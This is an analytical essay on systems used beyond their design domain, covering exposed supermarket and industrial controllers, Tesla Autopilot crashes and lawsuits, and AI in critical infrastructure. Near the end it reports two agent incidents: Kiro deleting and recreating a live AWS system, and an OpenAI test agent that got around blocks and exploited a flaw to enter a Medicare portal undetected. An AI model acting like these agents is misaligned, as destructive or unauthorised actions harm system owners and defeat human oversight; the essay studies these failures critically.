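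British supermarkets mostly use controllers from another company, Resource Data Management (RDM). In late October a researcher found a serious flaw in them. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* describes how retailers, government agencies and suppliers then took thousands of controllers off the open internet before anyone attacked them. RDM objected to comparisons with the European cases because an attacker would first have needed a piece of hardware. This requirement would have made an attack harder, but the Michigan researchers got past a similar one by using the same model of radio as the road agency.

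### The objection that this is ordinary poor security

Much of this looks like carelessness. Owners left factory passwords in place, missed updates and kept equipment that its maker no longer supported. Ghena and colleagues blamed a lack of security consciousness across the field. The FBI and its partners hold manufacturers ultimately responsible for making products secure by default. One could reasonably argue from this that the change of setting explains nothing, since competent engineers would have built in proper checks from the start.

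The objection is right about many of the individual weaknesses. The test from the air traffic cases, whether the builders had good reason to leave a case out, helps sort these weaknesses.

| Weakness | Where it appeared | Changed setting or fault anywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| PLC with few checks on who can reprogram it | US water, energy and local government sites | Changed setting, if its makers expected a closed plant |
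| Radio link without encryption | Michigan signals | Fault anywhere, because radio reaches anyone in range |
| Factory password left in place | Signals in Michigan, crossings in California and Denver | Fault anywhere, but less serious behind a lock |
| Hidden or predictable maintenance password | Danfoss and Copeland refrigeration controllers | Fault anywhere, but far more harmful on the internet |
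| No further updates from the maker | Older Danfoss controllers | Gradual change that called for replacement |

The crossings are the clearest cases of plain poor security. The makers built the units, including their Bluetooth, for use on public pavements, so the units were still within their design domain. The owners only had to change a password to secure them.

Hidden passwords are defects too, but the harm they do depends on the setting. TechRadar's *A nightmare scenario for supermarkets* reports that researchers at the security company Claroty found an undocumented way around the administrator's password on a Danfoss controller, so even a strong password would not have protected a shop. Copeland's controllers had a predictable maintenance password, which the company says its customers had asked for and which it has since removed. In *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical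 flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*, Jacobs quotes Copeland's software chief wondering whether a supplier should correct a customer who wants something less secure. Such a password is a small risk taken for convenience in a plant room that only contractors enter, but on a controller connected to the internet it may let a stranger spoil a shop's entire stock. The unprotected conversion on Ariane 4 also became dangerous only in a new setting.

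The Michigan signals are harder to classify. The controller had remote functions, so its intended purpose had grown to include network use, and the road agency was using it much as the maker intended. But its design domain had not grown to match, and the design still assumed that only authorised people could reach the network. By the test above this is a defect, because a company that sells a controller for use over a network should expect strangers to try to reach it. The assumption came from an earlier setting. Ghena and colleagues describe how signals went from electrical to computer-controlled to networked equipment, with each step seeming natural at the time, and how makers, customers and regulators were unprepared for the result.

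The PLC attacks are the best evidence for the argument about changed settings, because the agencies reported no new flaw in the products and the attackers used ordinary engineering tools. The agencies' emphasis on the manufacturer's responsibility seems too strong for a PLC designed decades ago for an isolated plant, because its designers could reasonably rely on that isolation for security. The emphasis is much fairer for a PLC sold recently with a network connection, whose maker knows that many customers will use the connection.

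The distinction affects what owners should do, because an update can fix a hidden password but cannot close an open network. Disconnecting guards against both problems, so the French shopkeepers' decision to disconnect is not evidence of which one the attackers used. Germany's information security office also recommended disconnecting. On 13 November it warned that even new patches could not rule out further flaws and that industrial controllers should therefore not be directly accessible from the internet, according to Rinke and Pasquini in *German watchdog warns some cooling systems remain vulnerable to hacking*. A week later Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw in its controllers, which it plans to fix in a future version.

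## Driver assistance used on roads it was not designed for

Car makers specify where their driver assistance should work, much of it in the owner's manual, but the car may still let a driver use the system elsewhere. Tesla told owners that the steering function of Autopilot, its driver assistance package, was for motorways and similar roads, but its cars let drivers switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough. After several fatal crashes on unsuitable roads, American investigators, regulators and courts have had to consider whether the driver or the maker should keep such a system within its limits.

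### Stating a limit and enforcing it

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the standard that the car industry uses to sort driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away under certain conditions. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed to work in. Only a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

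An operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, which can include roads, speeds, weather, location and lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, described Autopilot's limits in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, its report on a fatal crash in 2019. According to the manual, Tesla designed Autopilot for limited-access highways (those that vehicles join and leave by slip roads) with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Tesla ruled out city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and bad weather with poor visibility.

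To enforce a limit, a car has to measure the condition, compare it with what the designers allowed, and either refuse to start the system or hand control back to the driver. Some conditions are easy to measure. Tesla already blocked Autopilot functions if the seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open, the headlights were off or the car was going faster than 90 mph, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). To identify the road type, the car needs to know its position and have a map that classifies roads. NTSB investigators wrote in 2020 that Level 2 systems could already do this.

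Weather is a harder problem because the car has to detect how well its own cameras can see. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, covers this problem in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more ambitious Tesla package that is also Level 2. NHTSA examined whether FSD had failed to detect that glare, fog or dust was obscuring its view, and so had failed to warn drivers properly. In March 2026 it moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. A map of permitted roads would not solve the visibility problem, though it would have been enough for the crashes that first drew attention to Autopilot's limits.

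### Crossing lorries in Florida

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. NTSB investigators blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on the automation. They also found that Autopilot's design had let him disengage from driving for a long time and use the system in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance. Tesla responded that it would keep telling customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving and that they had to stay attentive (Fortune, 2017).

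The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a method for checking that carmakers had restricted their systems this way. The other five carmakers sent replies that the NTSB considered acceptable, but Tesla sent no official reply. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop such a method but would use its powers if it found a pattern of defects.

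On 1 March 2019 a similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A 50-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model 3 to work before dawn on US 441, a divided highway with 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles. A lorry pulled out of a farm entrance without stopping. The car hit the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath it, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

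NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

1. The driver turned on Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, 12.3 seconds before impact. He set it to 69 mph on a road with a 55 mph limit.
2. He turned on Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, 9.9 seconds before impact.
3. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no turning force from his hands on the steering wheel.
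4. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the collision warning or automatic emergency braking to react to crossing traffic.

The car did not warn the driver to hold the wheel. At that speed, the first alert came after about 25 seconds without detectable steering, during which the car would have travelled more than 770 metres. Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds when the car reached the lorry, so alerts on this schedule could not have prevented the crash, even if the driver had let go as soon as he switched it on. A road restriction would have stopped him from turning Autosteer on.

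The NTSB again attributed the crash primarily to the lorry driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention. It found that Autopilot's design, Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it, and NHTSA's failure to develop the checking method also contributed.

During another crash investigation, Tesla had told the NTSB that design domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This fairly describes how responsibility is divided at Level 2, but it is hard to reconcile with a manual that tells drivers which environments are acceptable. The designers apparently had good reason in 2019 to leave out crossing traffic, and if so, using Autopilot on US 441 was a misapplication. Unlike the engineers in the Ariane and air traffic cases, Tesla had put the limit in writing and had a practical way to enforce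 it.

### The federal defect investigation

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021 after what its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* calls an accumulation of crashes, including some in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was at first alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

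| What investigators found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have turned off Autosteer unintentionally | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: evidence was inconclusive | 131 | 4 |
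| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA excluded 377 of the 956 crashes (39%), so the total is not a count of Autopilot crashes, although people sometimes quote it as one. The agency's case rests mainly on the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact.

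These figures are good evidence that the drivers who crashed were not watching the road. They do not show how common this inattention was, because the sample leaves out drivers who saw a hazard and stopped. They also include no comparison between Autopilot users and people who look at their phones in ordinary cars.

The counts also provide little direct evidence about road restrictions, because NHTSA grouped crashes by how they happened, not by type of road. One example it describes closely resembles the two Florida crashes. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

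NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with very few limits on the conditions in which the system would operate. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other cars NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed assistance. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

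### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every model with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that, according to the wording Teslarati quotes, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls with it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

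With the update, Tesla thus chose to supervise drivers more closely outside the intended roads rather than prevent them from using the system there. This addresses the NTSB's recommendation on attention but not the one on restricting use. Closer supervision may help on a long journey, but it would have done less for the Delray Beach driver unless the additional checks took effect within a few seconds.

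NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, along with concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had issued other relevant updates outside the recall. The inquiry covers use in environments Tesla had not designed the system for. No conclusion appears to be public.

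By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Neither this completion rate nor the twenty crashes shows how well the software works. Nobody can tell whether crashes became less frequent without knowing how many miles drivers covered on Autopilot before and after the update.

### Benavides v. Tesla

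A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led to a jury trial over who should enforce the limits. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no central divider, where people often walk or park at the roadside. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

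McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at his speed, and that it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. Fortune (2025) reports that Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued him separately and settled. They then had to persuade a jury that Tesla shared the blame.

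The plaintiffs' argument about unrestricted use began with the manual, which reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads. Alan Moore, one of their experts, testified that the software already had an "Unavailable" state for Autosteer and that Tesla could have applied it on Card Sound Road. The car's behaviour that day supports him, because it shows the car had some means of recognising that the road was not a highway. Autopilot's cruise control limited the speed to 45 mph on such roads, and McGee exceeded that only by pressing the accelerator.

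The plaintiffs also criticised how the car dealt with inattention. In three months of owning it, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for ignoring warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Moore thought a week's suspension for each strikeout would have made McGee drive more carefully.

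Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. He might well have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. Moore conceded that predicting what McGee would have done without the system involved hypotheticals.

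The Key Largo crash is weaker evidence for road restrictions than the Delray Beach crash, because McGee was overriding the speed control and a restriction on Autosteer would not have stopped him from accelerating. The plaintiffs answered that without Autosteer he would have had to steer, which would have made it harder to search the floor for a phone. Judge Beth Bloom considered this inference reasonable enough for a jury to hear. She rejected Moore's opinions on driver training and on the risks of test software as unsupported. She also dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. The claims of defective design and inadequate warning went to trial.

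Tesla also pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. This supports Tesla's case that he was in control, but it also shows a weakness in the monitor. It registered him as attentive while he was looking at the floor, because it could not detect where he was looking.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states a driver with that much of the blame would have collected nothing if he had sued. The division of blame mattered less in this case because the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the system.

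The jury heard claims of three design defects (unrestricted use, weak driver monitoring and a failure to brake) and of inadequate warnings. The award does not separate them, so the verdict is not a clear ruling on road restrictions. Marquette University Law School reasonably concludes that the jury probably accepted the claims about unrestricted use and weak monitoring, since these were the major ones.

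Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the judges to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot crash cases, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

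### Systems locked to permitted roads

Some carmakers restrict their systems by location, usually with a digital boundary called a geofence. In 2019 the Cadillac CT6 offered hands-free driving only on geofenced roads. Tesla maintains that the CT6 was the only car with such a restriction that year, among more than 70 models with driver assistance. The plaintiffs' experts named both General Motors, which makes Cadillacs, and Ford as companies that restrict their systems this way.

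If Tesla's count is right, it weakens the NTSB's contrast between Tesla and other makers. Tesla's list of cars without a geofence includes BMW, Mercedes, Nissan and Volvo, all of which had sent the NTSB acceptable replies about restricting use. An acceptable reply evidently did not mean that a maker had already restricted its system to suitable roads. But the list is evidence only that leaving out a geofence was common, not that it was safe, and NHTSA criticized Tesla for combining few restrictions with weak monitoring.

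Tesla also argues that the Cadillac is a poor comparison because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel, so General Motors had to choose the roads carefully. This argument has some merit, because a maker that asks less of the driver needs to know more about the road, and restrictions tend to tighten as the driver's role shrinks. For example, Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, is authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. But the argument assumes that a driver with his hands on the wheel is watching the road, and McGee was not watching it.

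Restricting a system to an area does not guarantee that it can handle everything there. Waymo runs driverless taxis in set areas of American cities, and its cars have repeatedly broken traffic rules on school buses. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents came after the fix. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so this looks like a defect within the design domain, which a geofence cannot correct.

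The available data do not allow a fair comparison of crash rates between locked systems and others, which would help show whether locked systems are safer. Tesla receives some crash reports automatically from its cars, while most other makers learn about crashes mainly from customers' claims, so a simple count could make Tesla look worse than it is. NHTSA therefore looked at the circumstances of individual crashes instead.

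Tesla's own figures can undercount crashes. The company publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, typically as miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18% of crashes reported to American police involve an airbag, and NHTSA found that Tesla misses even some severe crashes, for example when the impact breaks the car's antenna.

Differences in where people drive can also make Autopilot look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars have one airbag crash every 8 million miles on motorways and one every 2 million on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers cover 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways but only 30% of their other miles, the overall rates are one crash every 6.2 million miles with Autopilot and one every 2.6 million without it. Autopilot would seem more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.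 A useful comparison would cover similar cars on the same type of road, which here means roads outside the design domain.

### Whether a restriction would make driving less safe

Tesla argues that a geofence would take a safety feature away from the many drivers who use it properly. It also says that Autopilot follows lane markings with cameras and does not depend on a map, so the judgment of a driver who can see the weather and traffic is a better guide to when to use it than a fixed boundary. Restricting Autopilot would also reduce the data Tesla collects to improve it. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support the appeal partly because they oppose any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers has replied that liability gives makers a reason to build safer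 products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

The safety benefit is possible, but Tesla's motion contains no crash figures for roads with cross traffic, and the plaintiffs had none to show that a geofence would reduce deaths. Restricting Autosteer would also remove less protection than Tesla implies, because automatic emergency braking is a separate function that works with Autopilot off. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed in 2016 that the braking probably works better with Autopilot on. A map can identify a road with 34 entrances in five miles, although Tesla is right that it cannot show current fog.

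Its argument about responsibility depends on drivers following the manual. NTSB investigators, citing their own cases and other research, found that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive watching. McGee's testimony suggests why a warning about responsibility may not be enough. He knew he was in charge, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes if he made a mistake. More broadly, NHTSA found a similar gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

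Tesla's marketing may have widened the gap. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a 2016 advertisement told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, over footage that later proved to be staged. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" in marketing was misleading. Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Mary Cummings testified for the plaintiffs that drivers had difficulty accessing the manual that explained the system's real limits. There is less evidence that the name itself caused overtrust. Cummings acknowledged that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users, and McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase.

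The evidence on attention is strong enough to justify restricting Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, even without reliable crash rates. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the emergency braking in these cars to handle a lorry pulling out from the side. The driver was the only protection against that hazard, so help with staying in his lane was not worth making him less likely to watch the road.

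## General-purpose AI models in control rooms and operations

A current general-purpose AI model would not repeat MYCIN's cholera mistake. These models learn from text on almost every subject, and a leading one would advise replacing the patient's fluids first. They also accept ordinary English, so users don't have to stick to a fixed vocabulary. A broader model is an improvement when an error comes from missing general knowledge.

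Broad training helps a general-purpose model less with local knowledge. A language model's training data may cover how pumps work but not the fact that one pump at a particular station trips if it starts while another is running. Often only the station's staff know such things, and they may never have written them down.

The design domain of a general-purpose model is also hard to define because the model has so many uses. Engineers can list the junctions, detectors and phases for which they built a traffic signal controller. Companies sell general-purpose models for almost any task involving text or code, far more than they could test. A plant owner who connects a model to equipment may be using it as advertised, but for work that nobody has tried it on. The owner also decides what the model can read, change and delete, and those permissions can matter more than the model's knowledge.

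### How far utilities have adopted AI

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in.

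The comparison with the 1990s fits the exposed industrial controllers well, since their owners connected them for convenience and learned later who else could reach them. The study's comparison between banks and utilities is less even. Pendleton and colleagues write that a model's failure at a bank might cause an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water. This compares a system that only informs a customer with one that acts on equipment. A utility that uses AI to rank its maintenance jobs runs a risk closer to the bank's.

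Most utilities seem to be nearer that end of the range. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports on the consultancy's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI. About 41 (68%) were doing so with generative AI, which includes language models, and about 23 (38%) with agentic AI, which can act on its own. The most mature uses were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management.

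The survey combines pilots with working systems, so it is better evidence of interest in AI than of dependence on it. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a similar gap in Britain, with limited information on where operators use AI and whether they could manage without it. RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop a way to monitor this, starting with detailed evidence on energy and water.

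### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven partner security agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises infrastructure owners. The partners are from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels, from the machinery up to the company's offices.

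| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
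| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows; other AI analyses plant data |

Language models typically belong at the top two levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners are firmest about physical safety, writing that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their concern is reliability, since a model can hallucinate and mislead operators. They add that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers, and that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing.

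The rule would still make sense if models stopped hallucinating. A model with more expertise than any operator could still respond too late to protect a turbine, and engineers would struggle to certify a device that might respond differently to the same reading. A switch that cuts the power at a fixed pressure suits the job better because it can do little else.

For other decisions, the agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Owners should therefore set thresholds at which a person steps in, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

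The driver assistance cases give some reason to doubt the first of these protections, since George McGee was the person involved when his Tesla ran the stop sign. CISA partly anticipates the problem, warning that staff may rely too heavily on AI and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses. Staff have time to do this when a reservoir fills over several hours, but not when an electrical fault needs a response in a fraction of a second.

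The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, which could let attackers in the same way they reached PLCs and refrigerators. Owners should ask suppliers whether the AI can run on site, and should always be able to switch it off.

The guidance is weaker in its fictional example of a company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if staff had stopped doing the inspections that would have found it.

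False alarms also need more attention than they get in the example. Elsewhere, CISA advises owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 generators will fail in the next 30 days, and that a model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It would flag 9 failing generators and about 50 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Staff might start to ignore them, as managers on Guam suppressed altitude warnings.

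### Language models that write PLC programs

A plant can also use a language model to write programs for its programmable logic controllers without involving the model in daily operation. Engineers can test each program before installing it, and the equipment then runs on fixed logic, so the model's speed and randomness matter much less.

*Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an early system of this kind called LLM4PLC. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, and the system works towards a program in Structured Text, a standard PLC language:

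1. The language model drafts the code.
2. A grammar checker and a compiler look for errors that would stop the code from running.
3. A verifier checks mathematically whether the program can break any of the rules that the engineer has specified for it.
4. The model revises the code in response to the errors, with guidance from the engineer.

On a manufacturing testbed, this process raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72% and cut the engineering work from hours to minutes. The developers also gave the model extra training and better prompts, so the improvement did not come from the checks alone. More than a quarter still failed, but the result dates from 2024, and current models write much better code.

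Even with a better model, the specification would still need to be complete, because the verifier can test only the rules people give it. The engineers who left Ariane 5's trajectory out of its specification would also have left it out of the rules.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test how the finished programs behave. *PLCWorld* runs them in a closed loop with a simulated plant, so each command affects later readings. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* evaluates them scan by scan. A scan is one cycle of reading inputs, running the program and setting outputs, which a PLC usually repeats many times a second.

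In a hypothetical example, an engineer asks a model for a program that keeps a tank filled to two metres. The model writes one that runs the pump whenever the level is below 2.00 metres and stops it otherwise. This program could pass a simpler test because it compiles and its output is right for any single reading. But ripples move the surface up and down by a centimetre, so when the tank is nearly full, the program starts and stops the pump with every ripple, which could burn out the motor.

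The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the levels at which the pump starts and stops, for instance 1.90 and 2.10 metres. A current model might well include this gap without being asked. If it did not, an engineer would find out only by running the program over many scans while the level changes. The test results would also depend on the simulator, as they did when the traffic controllers were moved from CityFlow to SUMO.

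There is less evidence about models that make decisions while equipment is running. In the tests on written traffic incidents, DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the traffic managers about 7% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for suggestions on an operator's screen, but it would be high for commands that nobody reviews.

### Kiro and the AWS disruption

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working after engineers used an AI coding agent called Kiro. The Financial Times reported the incident, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises their account, in which engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention and the interruption lasted 13 hours. To fix the problem, Kiro deleted and recreated a customer-facing system, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding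 tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent reportedly had a human operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

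The two accounts agree that the agent had too much access, but disagree about whether it mattered that an agent, rather than a person, was using it. Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent made it. That is true, although a single incident cannot show that agents make such errors more often than people do.

A stronger reply to Amazon is that permissions that are tolerable for an experienced operator may be unsafe for an agent. A company that lets an operator delete a live system relies on that operator to hesitate first. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible repair in a test environment, where no customer depends on the result. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro used the same repair on a live system, and no engineer was reviewing its work.

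Faulty permissions were therefore the main cause of the disruption, as Amazon maintains. If the reports are correct, deleting the system was also an incompetent choice. Task limits mattered less, because Kiro is meant for work like repairing software.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, among other safeguards. Peer review protects against poor judgement by both people and agents, so it is useful whichever side is right about the cause. Amazon gave a similar explanation for later incidents on its shopping site, saying that only one involved AI tools and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

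### The Medicare statistics portal

Kiro used access that people had given it, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a flaw that let it give the server instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files,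 and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contact with other government sites as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the later account of its attempts at the Institute.

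The breach happened mainly because the agent's training and instructions did not confine it to legitimate ways of answering a legitimate question. The agent had more than enough technical ability. Calling the breach incompetence would wrongly suggest that a more capable agent would have been safer, although knowing when to stop is arguably part of a researcher's competence.

Permissions were a secondary cause. The portal's flaw was a defect under the criterion used for the traffic signals, because anyone who runs a public website should expect hostile visitors. The portal was outdated, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected system. OpenAI had given an agent with reduced safeguards access to the open internet. Testing the agent on saved copies of websites would have kept it away from the real server.

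Unlike MYCIN, the agent also had a warning. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said blocks on the portal were telling the agent "no" and it found a way around them. A check that detects the edge of a system's domain is useful only if the system then stops or someone watching stops it.

Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past runs and had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it took time to report the breach after finding it because it was "validating and investigating the facts". *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Australian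 investigation will also consider why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. The delay did little harm because the breach involved aggregate health statistics, but an unnoticed change to a pumping station's settings could have done a great deal of harm over the same period.

### When narrowness protects

A program that could only download published tables would not have broken into the portal. This benefit of narrowness seems to contradict McCarthy, who treated MYCIN's narrowness as its weakness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for narrowness in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* because they fear that general agents will pursue goals nobody intended. They list several ways to reduce the danger, including confining an AI's knowledge to one field, limiting what it can do, and letting it plan only a short way ahead.

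Limiting what a system knows has different effects from limiting what it can do, and most of the disagreement comes from treating the two limits as the same. The table sorts some of the systems by both.

| | Actions that can do little direct harm | Actions that can do serious harm |
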